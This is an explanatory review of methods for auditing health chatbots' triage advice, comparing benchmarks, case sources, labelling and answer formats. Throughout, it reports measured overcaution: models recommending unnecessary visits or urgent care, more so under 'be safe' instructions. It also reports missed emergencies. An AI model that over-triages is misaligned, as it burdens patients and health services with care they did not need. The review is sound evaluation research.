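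Audits do find excessive caution in health chatbots, but how much they find depends on how the auditors ask the question. The newest models in the general audits published so far are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from the first half of 2026.

AcuityBench, published by Linzmayer and colleagues in May 2026, tested twelve models by having them choose a triage level and, separately, answer the same cases as they would in a conversation. One of the twelve, GPT-4.1, also judged how urgent the conversational replies were. The table shows five of the twelve models.

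| Model | Over-triage, choosing a level | Over-triage, conversation | Under-triage, choosing a level | Under-triage, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 7.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.2% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 6.8% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.5% | 3.6% | 16.5% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 2.5% | 15.4% | 35.7% |

Half of these cases are emergencies, which can't be over-triaged, so the rates are about twice as high among the remaining cases. GPT-5.4 was too cautious in roughly 28% of those when it had to choose a level and in 10% in conversation. The models also varied widely on home-care cases. When choosing a level, the best two (GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1) over-triaged 13% of these cases, while Llama 3.3 over-triaged 84%.

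All twelve models over-triaged less and under-triaged more in conversation than when they had to answer with a letter. In emergencies they often started with mild advice, such as contacting a doctor, and listed the reasons to go to hospital further down. Starting with mild advice gave better answers for patients who could stay at home. On this evidence, an audit that requires a letter answer will exaggerate how cautious a chatbot is with ordinary users.

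By contrast, most models leaned towards caution in CARE-Bench, which Hua and colleagues published in August 2026, even though this test also let them answer in their own words. It has 269 messages from patients who reveal their symptoms in stages, and the correct response to each is one of four: ask for more information, advise self-care or monitoring, recommend a non-urgent visit, or recommend urgent care (including same-day care). The researchers ran every message twice, once as written and once with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

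| Model | Over-triage, no instruction | Over-triage, with instruction | Under-triage, no instruction | Under-triage, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.9% | 39.4% | 17.5% | 4.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.7% | 33.1% | 17.5% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.4% | 21.2% | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| Gemini Pro | 7.1% | 11.2% | 56.5% | 42.8% |

Eight of the eleven models over-triaged more often than they under-triaged without the instruction, and ten did so with it. Gemini Pro was the exception both times. It rarely recommended unnecessary care, but even with the instruction it failed to recommend a clinician to 64% of the patients who needed one. (The researchers limited replies to about 225 words, which may have cut off the recommendation in some of the longer ones.)

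These rates are not comparable with those in AcuityBench. Only 19% of the CARE-Bench messages call for urgent care, so there is much more room for over-triage. More than a quarter call for a follow-up question, and the test counts recommending a visit at that point as over-triage, even if the patient turns out to need one. With the instruction, the models recommended a non-urgent visit in 338 of the 814 replies that should have asked for more information. A stricter reader might classify those recommendations as premature instead of overly cautious.

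The self-care cases do not have this problem, and their results closely resemble those of the symptom checkers. The eleven models gave the right advice in 54.7% of these cases without the instruction to be "safe" and 45.3% with it. Their usual mistake was to recommend a non-urgent visit. The symptom checkers of 2015 and 2020 that could recommend self-care did so in 46% of such cases, and by 2020 their usual mistake was the same. The cases differ, so this does not prove that there has been no progress, but the instruction evidently makes modern chatbots less likely to recommend self-care.

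Some of the newer models also recommended urgent care to many patients who did not need it. GPT-5.5 did so for 18.3% of these patients and Claude Opus 4.7 for 10.1%. With the instruction, these rates fell slightly, to 16.5% and 8.3%, and both models missed fewer urgent cases. The instruction therefore mainly moved patients from self-care to routine appointments, which would slightly reduce demand on emergency departments and increase it on GPs.

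These tests don't show how cautious doctors would be with the same text. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues asked ten physicians and five models whether patients should manage at home, see a clinician in person, or have a test or referral. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. The comparison somewhat favours the physicians, because the correct answer was the majority view of three of them, including the one being scored. The models are also old by now. The most accurate, GPT-4o, scored 91.7%, against 90.5% for the physicians.

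When the researchers rewrote a message in more emotional or colloquial language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, and the models often became more likely to recommend unnecessary care. The change was smaller on average, but still present, in cases where most physicians gave the same answer to both versions. Because worried people don't write the way test vignettes are written, audits that use tidy cases may underestimate over-triage among the users most likely to be alarmed by it.

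Some audits, however, have found chatbots that were not cautious enough. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, which used Japanese symptom vignettes, found persistent under-triage of cases with warning signs. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* describes an assistant built for patients that over-triaged only 11.0% of 364 non-urgent and self-care cases, well below its developers' limit of 30%. But it missed 6.9% of urgent cases, above the limit of 5%, and under-triaged 18.4% of non-urgent ones, above the limit of 15%. The assistant advised self-care in 93 cases, while the physicians considered it appropriate in 59.

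## Choosing the cases and their correct answers

Audits differ in how often they find health chatbots too cautious, partly because they use different cases. An audit team has to decide where its cases come from, how many to include at each triage level and how much the patient in each case knows. Then it has to decide the right advice for each case.

### Four sources of cases

In *Vergleich von Ersteinschätzungssystemen*, a German talk on comparing triage tools, Kopka (2026) orders tests from the easiest to control to the most realistic. The order starts with cases written by experts, followed by cases told from the patient's point of view, and ends with use in ordinary care.

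Clinicians write most test cases. Semigran and colleagues took theirs from textbooks and similar material. In *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes in benchmarking the performance*, El-Osta, Webber and colleagues (2022) used 139 cases written by GPs from the Royal College of General Practitioners, covering 18 fields from cardiology to dentistry. Writing cases lets a team include as many sore throats or strokes as it likes, but the patients' symptoms tend to be neater than in real life. Teams also often reuse old cases, and 90% of those in *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers* came from earlier audits. Reuse is a particular problem when testing chatbots, which may have been trained on the published cases and answers.

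Patients' own posts avoid some of these problems. For *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) collected 8,794 posts over two weeks in June 2023 from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where doctors answer medical questions. They removed duplicates and posts of more than 1,000 characters, then drew at random from the remaining 5,388. They rejected posts that included a picture or laboratory values, and those whose writer had already seen a clinician about the problem. They also set a quota for each type of symptom, such as five cases of muscle or bone pain, to match what people enter into symptom checkers. They read 526 posts to get 45 cases, and corrected only typing errors and units in them.

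Past mistakes are a third source of cases. Swedish healthcare providers must report events that seriously harmed a patient or could have done so. Ilicki, Edman and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, found 146 reports of errors in telephone advice from 2010 to 2021 and turned 64 of them into usable vignettes. Seven physicians entered the vignettes into a Swedish symptom checker, which gave the right advice in 91% of 390 valid runs. That figure is hard to interpret because the correct answers and the tool's rules both came from the national telephone triage guidelines. The team also left out patients with extremely atypical symptoms.

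Finally, a team can test a tool on real patients. In *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center*, Meer, Rahm and colleagues (2024) had 2,543 people at a Swiss hospital use a symptom checker called SMASS pathfinder before they saw a doctor. Meer founded and runs the company that makes it, though none of its employees helped run the trial. In *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, Fraser, Crossland and colleagues (2023) reused the symptoms that 37 American emergency patients had entered into Ada. By emergency physicians' judgment, Ada was too cautious in 24% of these cases, and the version of ChatGPT 4.0 available at the time was too cautious in 3%.

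| Source of cases | Study | Cases | Self-care | Most urgent level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by clinicians | Semigran and colleagues | 45 | 15 | 15 |
| Written by clinicians | El-Osta and colleagues | 139 | 22 | 32 |
| Patients' online posts | Kopka and colleagues | 45 | 13 | 2 |
| Reported triage errors | Ilicki and colleagues | 64 | 0 | 46 |
| Patients at a hospital | Meer and colleagues | 2,543 | no single label | no single label |

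(The self-care count for the online posts is the one that fits the published accuracy figures.)

The Swedish cases can be used to check whether a tool repeats known mistakes, but they are of little use for measuring excessive caution. Over-triage was possible in only 96 of the 390 runs and occurred in nine. Seven of those nine were among the 18 runs for patients who needed a planned appointment. That is a rate of 39%, but it is based on only three patients. The Swiss study has a similar weakness despite its size, because everyone in it had already decided to go to hospital. The tool recommended self-care for only 77 of them (3%).

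### What changed when patients wrote the cases

Kopka and colleagues gave their new cases to 198 American lay people, twelve symptom checkers and five language models from late 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They compared the results with those on Semigran's cases.

| | Lay people, old cases | Lay people, new cases | Symptom checkers, old cases | Symptom checkers, new cases | Language models, old cases | Language models, new cases |
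|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all cases | 60.9% | 62.4% | 48.9% | 67.8% | 57.8% | 67.6% |
| Correct, emergencies | 67.5% | 78.6% | 54.4% | 75.0% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Correct, non-emergencies | 68.4% | 73.2% | 60.6% | 76.4% | 88.0% | 95.3% |
| Correct, self-care cases | 46.7% | 34.6% | 31.7% | 46.8% | 18.7% | 6.2% |
| Safe (at least as urgent as the label) | 84.2% | 90.7% | 85.6% | 83.7% / 92.2% | 87.1% | 95.6% |
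| Share of errors that were over-triage | 60.1% | 74.6% | 56.6% | 52.5% / 74.0% | 73.6% | 86.5% |

(Two students entered the new cases into the symptom checkers, and the paired figures give one result for each.)

Accuracy rose for both kinds of software, probably because of the case mix more than any improvement in the tools. Thirty of the 45 new cases needed a non-urgent appointment, so a program that always printed "see a doctor" would have scored 66.7%, about the same as the language models and the symptom checkers. The same program would have scored 33.3% on Semigran's cases. The symptom checkers also benefited from lenient scoring, since the team counted a case as solved if either student got the right answer.

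The tendency to over-triage, which Kopka and colleagues define as the share of errors that are too urgent, needs the same care. For language models, it rose from 73.6% on the old cases to 86.5% on the new ones. But the share of all their answers that were too urgent, calculated by subtracting accuracy from safety, hardly changed, going from 29.3% to 28.0%. The models made fewer under-triage errors, at least partly because the new set had only two emergencies to miss, so over-triage made up more of their errors. Lay people's over-triage did increase, from about 23% to 28% of answers. For symptom checkers, whether over-triage rose or fell depended on which student entered the case.

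The self-care row is better evidence of excessive caution because it does not depend on the number of emergencies. The language models recognised only 6.2% of the patient-written self-care cases, a third of their rate on the textbook cases. The labels may explain some of this difference, since the researchers acknowledge that their cases may be more ambiguous than the textbook ones. Still, an audit with only textbook cases would have made these models look less cautious than they were on the patient-written cases.

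The ranking of the tools changed too. Drugs.com fell from first of twelve symptom checkers to joint seventh, while Symptomate rose from joint last to joint third and NHS 111's online tool from eighth to joint first. A health service choosing the top symptom checker would therefore have picked a different one depending on which set of cases was used. GPT-4 came first among the language models on both sets, but Llama 2 rose from last to second. Only about three points separated the five models on the new cases, so their order on that set means little.

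### How much the patient knows

A vignette contains only what its author thought to include, so it may not answer a question that a real patient could. One of the Swedish cases was a 26-year-old woman with a cough and a heavy feeling in her chest. The symptom checker asked whether she was breathless at rest, when walking or only during exercise, and its advice depended on the answer. The case did not include this information, so Ilicki and colleagues dropped it along with four others.

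The most useful details to add are those a patient at home would know, such as when the pain began and how bad it is, rather than blood test results. Two physicians on Schmieding and colleagues' team added such details to the Semigran cases before testing symptom checkers in 2020.

The person entering a case has to make up whatever it leaves out. El-Osta and colleagues had two lay people and four research assistants, none with medical training, enter the same 139 cases into the symptom checker Healthily. All six followed the same instructions, such as to assume that the patient did not smoke, was not pregnant and had no serious medical history. Even so, agreement on the resulting triage advice was only moderate overall and weakest for urgent cases.

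Medical training does not solve this. Ilicki's seven testers were physicians, but the team excluded 58 of their runs because the testers had added or omitted symptoms. In one, a tester reported sudden arm weakness for a woman who had only pain and swelling after an operation, and the tool's advice rose from care within a few hours to immediate care. If the team had kept that run, it would have counted as over-triage, although the tool's advice was reasonable for the symptoms entered.

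Stricter instructions for testers probably help. Meczner, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers*, told testers to enter only symptoms stated in the vignette, though they could use synonyms. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* recommends using at least two testers and having them choose "not sure" when the case does not give the answer. Pasting the whole case into a chatbot avoids the problem until the chatbot asks a question.

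### Which cases separate good tools from bad

In *How suitable are clinical vignettes for the evaluation of symptom checker apps?*, Kopka, Feufel and colleagues (2023) applied test theory to the audits by Semigran and by Hill. School examiners use the same theory to check whether each question distinguishes strong students from weak ones.

They first measured each case's difficulty by calculating how many tools solved it. Difficulty matters because symptom checkers often cannot process every case, and those they do process may be the easier ones. In Semigran's audit, Symptomate was right in 9 of 14 cases and ranked fifth of fifteen. Its 14 cases were more than ten percentage points easier than average, and after a correction for difficulty it dropped to eleventh.

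They then calculated each case's item-total correlation, which measures whether tools that solve the case also tend to do well on the others. A value near zero means that the case does not help distinguish better tools from worse ones. A negative value means that worse tools solve it more often. Twelve of 41 cases in Semigran's audit and 18 of 45 in Hill's had negative values. A few cases had no value because every tool or no tool had solved them. The case with the lowest value in Hill's audit described a patient with typical hay fever. It left out whether the patient had already tried an antihistamine, so advising either a pharmacy visit or an appointment was defensible.

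Vague cases cannot be the whole explanation, though. When the researchers compared each of Semigran's cases only with others at the same triage level, the number of negative values fell from twelve to one. So a tool that did well on one emergency tended to do well on other emergencies, but not necessarily on colds. We would expect this pattern if some tools are more cautious than others, because a more cautious tool gets more emergencies right but more self-care cases wrong. The pattern is a good reason to choose cases and report results separately for each triage level.

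Selecting cases by test theory can also remove the wrong ones. Kopka and Feufel (2024), in *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research*, tried to shorten the Reddit set by deleting cases that no tool had solved and those with negative correlations, then keeping the most informative cases for each type of symptom. For lay people and symptom checkers, the set shrank by 40% and most results stayed close to the originals. The method failed for the five language models, because all five got the same nine cases wrong and most of the other cases had no usable correlation.

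The models had particular trouble with self-care cases, so deleting every case they all got wrong would have removed much of the evidence that they over-triage. Although a case that every chatbot fails can't help rank them, it is very useful for measuring a fault they share. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* allows teams to keep such cases if physicians can solve them and they are clinically plausible, and an audit of excessive caution should always keep the ones that meet these conditions.

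### Setting the reference label

Clinicians should label the cases independently, using only the information given to the tool and without knowing what it advised. Meer and colleagues excluded the treating doctors from their panels because an examination or a blood test could have changed those doctors' view of how urgent the symptoms sounded.

Before the clinicians settle on a final label, the team should measure how far they agreed. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases to which they gave the same label, but some of that agreement is luck. Suppose two doctors each call 10% of cases emergencies. If they chose at random, they would still agree 82% of the time, mostly on non-emergencies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

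kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If our two doctors actually agree on 90% of cases, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is much more common than the others, which is why Ilicki and colleagues used Gwet's AC1 instead to compare their testers' results. For our two doctors, AC1 would be 0.88. Since the same answers can look mediocre or excellent depending on the statistic, an audit should also publish the labels that each clinician gave.

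El-Osta and colleagues had three independent GPs relabel cases that came with labels from the Royal College, and published how often each GP chose each level.

| | Self-care | Primary care | Urgent care | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 22 | 85 | 32 | 0 |
| First GP | 19 | 72 | 45 | 3 |
| Second GP | 15 | 86 | 38 | 0 |
| Third GP | 15 | 41 | 83 | 0 |

Kappa was 0.66 for self-care, 0.44 for urgent care and 0.24 for primary care. The third GP considered 83 cases urgent, compared with 32 in the original labels. A chatbot that gave exactly this GP's advice would over-triage at least 51 of the 139 cases, or 37%, if judged by the original labels.

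When the team combined both sets of labels, Healthily's measured accuracy rose from 43.3% to 61.9%. Much of this increase came from a drop in the number of runs recorded as having no triage result, from 127 to 14, rather than from better labels. Among runs with a result, accuracy rose from 56% to 63%. Even with the combined labels, Healthily's advice was too urgent in 64% of runs on self-care cases.

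For borderline cases, a range of acceptable labels, such as the pairs of levels in the ChatGPT Health audit, often reflects the uncertainty better than a single label. *Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy* included borderline cases because real patients often do not match textbook descriptions. But a range can hide over-triage. If the acceptable answers for a sore throat run from self-care to an appointment tomorrow, a chatbot that always recommends the appointment is scored as making no errors. Audits that use ranges should therefore also report how often the advice was at the most urgent end.

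Meer and colleagues used ranges throughout, and their study shows why both kinds of error need the same scrutiny. One physician from a first panel set a range of acceptable levels for each patient. The tool's advice was below the range for 210 patients and above it for 450. Two more physicians then reviewed the 210 cases of apparent under-triage, after which only 50 still counted as under-triage. A majority of a final panel of five considered four cases probably harmful, but the panel did not reach that view unanimously in any case.

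The second review did not cover the 450 cases of apparent over-triage, so the ratio of over-triage to under-triage errors rose from about two to one to nine to one. The researchers expect that reviewing those cases would reduce over-triage as well. If it removed the same proportion of errors as it did for under-triage, the over-triage rate would fall from 17.7% to about 4%, but there is no particular reason to expect the proportions to match.

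### A disputed case of chest pain

Clinicians who agree on what could be wrong with a patient can still disagree about the label. El-Osta and colleagues give the example of a case that is most likely indigestion, less likely costochondritis (inflammation where the ribs join the breastbone) and least likely a heart attack. The Royal College had based its labels on the most likely illness, which here might mean self-care, but the independent GPs had instructions to use the most serious one, which means urgent care.

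| Advice | Label based on indigestion | Label based on heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Try an antacid | correct | under-triage by two levels |
| See a GP | over-triage by one level | under-triage by one level |
| Go to an emergency department | over-triage by two levels | correct |

If a patient in a case labelled self-care could realistically be having a heart attack, the label is too low, and the audit wrongly counts a chatbot's advice to go to hospital as over-triage. In a set with 15 self-care cases, each such error can add almost seven percentage points to the over-triage rate for self-care.

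El-Osta and colleagues prefer to base the correct answer on the most serious possible illness because it is safer for patients. That makes sense for this case, but as a general rule it would make excessive caution almost impossible to detect. Nearly every headache could be a brain haemorrhage and would therefore be labelled an emergency, so a tool that sends everyone to hospital would again be marked correct. It is better to ask clinicians what they would advise someone who gave them only the information in the case, because they can then consider how likely the serious illness is as well as how bad it would be.

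Adding detail to a vague case can sometimes make the correct answer clear. A 24-year-old who has had a burning feeling after large meals for months, and whose antacids work, can probably stay at home, but a 60-year-old who has had pressure in the chest for an hour can't. If the team wants to keep the case vague because patients write that way, it should accept a range of answers or report the over-triage rate with and without the case.

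### The minimum for an audit of caution

*How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* suggests at least 45 cases, mainly because one person can write and enter that many in a reasonable time. For measuring over-triage, the number of self-care and routine cases matters more than the total. If a chatbot over-triages half of all self-care cases, a set with 15 of them gives a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. The margin is about 14 points with 50 cases and about 10 with 100. Running the same cases repeatedly does not narrow these margins.

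An audit of caution therefore needs at least 50 self-care cases, and preferably 100, with a similar number of routine ones. It also needs some emergency cases, so a chatbot cannot score well by telling everyone to stay at home. The team can later weight the results to match the mix of patients who use the tool. Most of the milder cases should come from patients' own messages. The team should keep the worry in these messages and not fill in missing details.

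At least two clinicians should label each case from that text alone, and the team should publish each clinician's answer along with the final label. Readers can then check how much of the over-triage occurred in cases where every clinician would have told the patient to stay at home.

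## Putting the cases to a chatbot and classifying its advice

Once the cases have labels, the auditor puts them to the chatbot and assigns its advice to a triage level. Choosing a level is hard because chatbots rarely mention only one. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.4 in April 2026 and counted how many of five levels of care, from self-care to calling 911, each reply named. The average was about four. An auditor who recorded the most urgent level in each reply would probably find over-triage in most mild cases, but would find very little by recording the mildest level instead.

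Making the chatbot answer with a single letter avoids this problem but can change the advice. The auditor must also decide whether to send one message or hold a conversation, whether to test the consumer app or the model behind it, and who will read the replies.

### The same cases in four formats

Fraile Navarro and colleagues have tested the effect of format on the Mount Sinai team's own cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* reports how six models (GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) handled the 60 main vignettes from the ChatGPT Health test. The researchers used only the baseline variant of each vignette and presented it in four ways:

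- **Original prompt, letter:** the Mount Sinai prompt word for word, which asked for an explanation, a letter and a confidence score
- **Original wording, free text:** the same description without the instructions on how to answer
- **Patient-style message, free text:** the same facts rewritten the way a patient might put them
- **Patient-style message, letter:** the same rewrite, followed by a request for one letter and nothing else

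A language model wrote the patient-style messages, and a physician compared all 60 with the originals. Eight changed the content or the apparent urgency (one added "I don't have labs"), so the team replaced them. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each assigned every free-text reply to one of the four triage levels. The free-text results below are averages across the two models.

| Format | Replies | Advice within the accepted range | Emergencies under-triaged |
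|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter | 720 | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 360 | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style message, free text | 720 | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style message, letter | 720 | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six percentage points, but the under-triage rate for emergencies tripled between the first format and the third. That rate and ChatGPT Health's 51.6% come from the same four asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes. The 50.0% here is similar but has a different cause, because ChatGPT Health was answering with letters. On the four baseline variants alone, ChatGPT Health missed one emergency.

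In the team's earlier experiment, by contrast, GPT-5.2 and both Gemini models did badly on an asthma emergency when they had to choose a letter (the Gemini models were correct 6 and 0 times out of 25) but gave the right advice every time in free text. The two Claude models were right in both formats. But the team had written that asthma case itself, with the help of language models. On Mount Sinai's asthma vignette without measurements, the judges counted none of the 12 free-text replies to the patient-style message as emergency advice, compared with two of 12 when the models had to give a letter. So the earlier result does not show that ChatGPT Health would have handled Mount Sinai's asthma patient correctly in free text.

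Free text did not remove the tendency to over-triage either. The two judges made 1,440 judgements on the replies to patient-style messages, 170 of over-triage and 137 of under-triage. These totals understate the difference, because 28 of the 60 vignettes cannot be over-triaged: emergency care counts as correct in them, according to the label counts in a companion study of the same vignettes, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026). In the other 32, the over-triage rate was 22%. Under-triage was possible in 50 vignettes and occurred in 11% of judgements on those. Leaving out the measurements tripled under-triage, from 34 judgements to 103, but raised over-triage only from 76 to 94.

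The companion study looked for the cause of the format effect in three small open models whose internal activity researchers can inspect. Free text raised the accuracy of the smallest, Gemma 3 4B, from 55.0% to 71.7%, but lowered the accuracy of the larger Gemma 3 12B from 81.7% to 71.7%. Most of the answers that changed moved by one triage level. The smallest model often chose B (an appointment within weeks) when C was correct. Its accuracy rose to 69.8% when the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which advice, so much of its error came from the assignment of letters rather than from its medical judgment. An audit that asks for letters should therefore repeat at least some cases with the letters in a different order.

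The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether a case was an emergency. The classifiers were almost perfectly accurate while the model was processing the patient's description, but less accurate just before it answered. The researchers suggest that the format mainly affects how a model turns its reading of the case into an answer. However, accuracy fell about as much before a free-text answer as before a letter answer, so this drop alone cannot explain why the formats gave different results.

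The replication team acknowledges limits to its study. Each format produced a new reply, so a difference between formats could come from different advice or from different scoring. Judges scored only the free-text replies, and the original prompt asked for an explanation while the patient-style letter format forbade one. The team tested models through a programming interface rather than testing ChatGPT Health itself, ran each case at most twice, and relied on a single physician for its checks. It changed the paper's title from "not model capability" to "not only model capability" because the results cannot rule out that the models themselves are at fault.

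### A ketoacidosis patient without test results

One vignette shows how good advice can count as a miss. A 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes has been very thirsty and urinating a lot all day. He feels slightly sick and has mild stomach discomfort, but he is not confused and can keep down small sips of water. One version adds laboratory results, including high glucose and ketones, and in that version every model sent him to the emergency department in every format. The other version gives no results.

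| Format, version without results | Emergency advice, first judge | Emergency advice, second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter | 12 of 12 | no judge needed |
| Original wording, free text | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Patient-style message, free text | 3 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Patient-style message, letter | 12 of 12 | no judge needed |

The models' free-text advice was that this looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check his glucose and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore advice for other circumstances. They often took "get seen today" as the main recommendation. The scale has no level for same-day care, so they recorded it as C, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The reference label was D, so the reply counted as under-triage.

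If the man follows the advice and his ketones are as high as in the other version, he goes to hospital, as the label requires. He also goes if he has no way to test. He sees a doctor elsewhere that day only if the readings are reassuring, in which case he may not have ketoacidosis. The advice could still fail if he reads "get seen today" and skips the test, so an auditor shouldn't treat it as the same as "go to the emergency department now". But it is much better than telling him to find an appointment within two days.

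The physician who checked a sample of the replies also read one of these as level C, but considered C appropriate and the reply safe. The researchers add that someone with known type 1 diabetes would normally have a glucose meter. The reading was removed from the vignette, but the patient could have supplied it in his next message.

### Why one letter cannot hold conditional advice

The reply to the ketoacidosis patient is conditional advice, meaning that its urgency depends on something the user is asked to check, report or watch for. In the replication, 60% of the 720 free-text replies to patient-style messages made more urgent care depend on information the model did not have. For the four emergency vignettes, 34 of 48 replies did this. Of all the replies, 37% asked the patient at least one question and 9% asked for a measurement before deciding. The team found these replies by searching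 for keywords, so the percentages are approximate.

Conditional advice contains at least two triage levels and the fact that decides between them, but a letter records only one level. In one example from the companion study, a patient had symptoms of high blood pressure. The model's advice was to go to the emergency department if the reading was over 180/120, to a clinic that day or the next if the upper number was between 140 and 180, and to a doctor within one to two weeks if it was lower. Both judges recorded this advice as B, the least urgent of the three levels.

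When those judges could also choose "deferred", they used it for only four of that model's 60 replies. The label was for replies that did not commit to any level, but many conditional replies do have a main recommendation. It also covered advice to see a doctor without saying when, a different problem that needs its own code.

In mild cases, conditional advice can make a chatbot look too cautious. A sensible reply about a sore throat might recommend rest and fluids, and seeing a doctor if a fever lasts more than three days. An auditor who counts that conditional advice as a referral will record over-triage. Linzmayer and colleagues avoided this in AcuityBench by allowing a home-care reply to recommend seeing a doctor if symptoms get worse or last too long. They counted a reply as emergency advice only if it made a clear and direct referral to emergency care.

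This rule is reasonable, but it lowers the recorded urgency of replies like the one to the ketoacidosis patient. Where a model's letter answer and its conversational reply disagreed, the conversational reply was scored as less urgent 91% of the time on average. Some of the drop in over-triage that AcuityBench found in conversation may therefore come from the scoring.

An auditor should separate checks the user can make now from signs to watch for later. "If your ketones are high, go to hospital" makes today's advice depend on a test the user has yet to do, whereas "Come back if the fever lasts" does not change today's advice to stay at home.

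### Letting the chatbot ask

A doctor who lacks an important fact can ask for it, but many audits don't let the chatbot do the same. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, for example, required each patient message to contain every fact needed for triage and the chatbot to return a label. Such a test measures how well a chatbot judges a complete case, but not whether it would ask for facts that a real user left out.

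CARE-Bench, by Hua and colleagues, tests chatbots by revealing each case in up to three stages. Its 500 cases provide 1,059 points at which a chatbot must respond. GPT-5.5 reconstructed the cases from medical consultations and clinicians' follow-up questions, and human reviewers checked flagged cases and a sample of the rest. The correct response is one of four actions, ranging from asking for information to recommending urgent care, and it can change as the patient says more. A dizzy patient who then mentions weakness on one side of the body needs emergency care, but self-care may be enough for one who had skipped a meal and quickly recovered.

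The eleven models faced 74 test messages where the right action was to ask, which produced 814 replies in each of two conditions.

| | No instruction | Instruction to be brief and safe |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for information, as they should have | 19.0% | 33.5% |
| Recommended a non-urgent visit too early | 282 (34.6%) | 338 (41.5%) |

The models did poorly even when the instruction told them to ask for any further information they needed to choose an action. But a reply that both asked a question and recommended a visit counted as a recommendation, so the 33.5% excludes such replies.

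Messages that contained too little information account for about three-fifths of all the over-triage that CARE-Bench found with the instruction. On messages that contained enough information, over-triage (15.9%) and under-triage (17.2%) were about equally common. The scoring treats asking for more information as less urgent than self-care, so even "rest and see how you feel" counts as over-triage when the chatbot should have asked. An auditor should therefore report premature advice separately from excessive caution. Premature advice can still waste an appointment, but the developer would fix it by making the chatbot ask more questions, not by making its advice less cautious.

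Models were more accurate once the patient had disclosed everything. With the instruction, their average accuracy in the 62 publicly released test cases was 73.9% at the final stage and 58.4% across all stages. They chose the right action at every stage in only 34.9% of cases. A test that uses only complete descriptions would miss most of the errors made at earlier stages.

In CARE-Bench, the model receives everything the patient has said so far but none of its own earlier replies, and the patient's next message doesn't depend on the model's questions, so the test still differs from a real conversation. Software can play the patient instead. *SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated users to test MedGemma, ChatGPT and Claude over more than 5,000 conversation turns in several languages. Like real users, the simulated ones can be confused, misspell words or give one-word answers.

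Fraile Navarro and colleagues prefer to write the patient's answers in advance. Scripted answers cannot cover every question, but they probably suit an audit of caution better because a simulated patient might invent a symptom, as the physicians testing the Swedish symptom checker sometimes did, which can change the correct triage level. The ketoacidosis script would need a ketone reading, and the sore throat script would need the patient's temperature and how long the fever has lasted. The patient can answer "I don't know" to anything else.

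### The app or the model behind it

Most audits use an application programming interface (API), which lets software send messages directly to a model. This is much faster than pasting cases into an app by hand. But a consumer app can add hidden instructions, memories of earlier conversations and other features, so the same model may reply differently to the app's users.

Pu and colleagues compared the API with the ChatGPT app, using new conversations with no stored personal data. GPT-5.3 asked the patient for more information in 54% of replies through the API and 76% in the app. ChatGPT Health, which they tested in August 2026, did so in 91%. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern, with 77% through the API and 52% in the app. An auditor therefore can't correct API results by adding a fixed amount.

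The levels of care named in the replies varied only slightly more between the app and the API than between repeated runs of either one. This supports using the API for audits, although a reply can name a level of care without recommending it. The researchers also found that ChatGPT Health did not activate for eight of the 50 questions, and all eight were about someone other than the user. A parent asking about a child might therefore get ordinary ChatGPT instead.

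Studies outside triage also show that a chatbot's behaviour can differ between its API and its app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026 on general knowledge, reasoning, bias and flattery. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the apps. Copying the apps' known instructions and changing the available settings did not reliably close the gap. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that the older ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat app as through the API, while differences in behaviour were much smaller for ChatGPT-5. An audit that tested ChatGPT-4o's caution only through the API could therefore have badly misjudged what app users saw.

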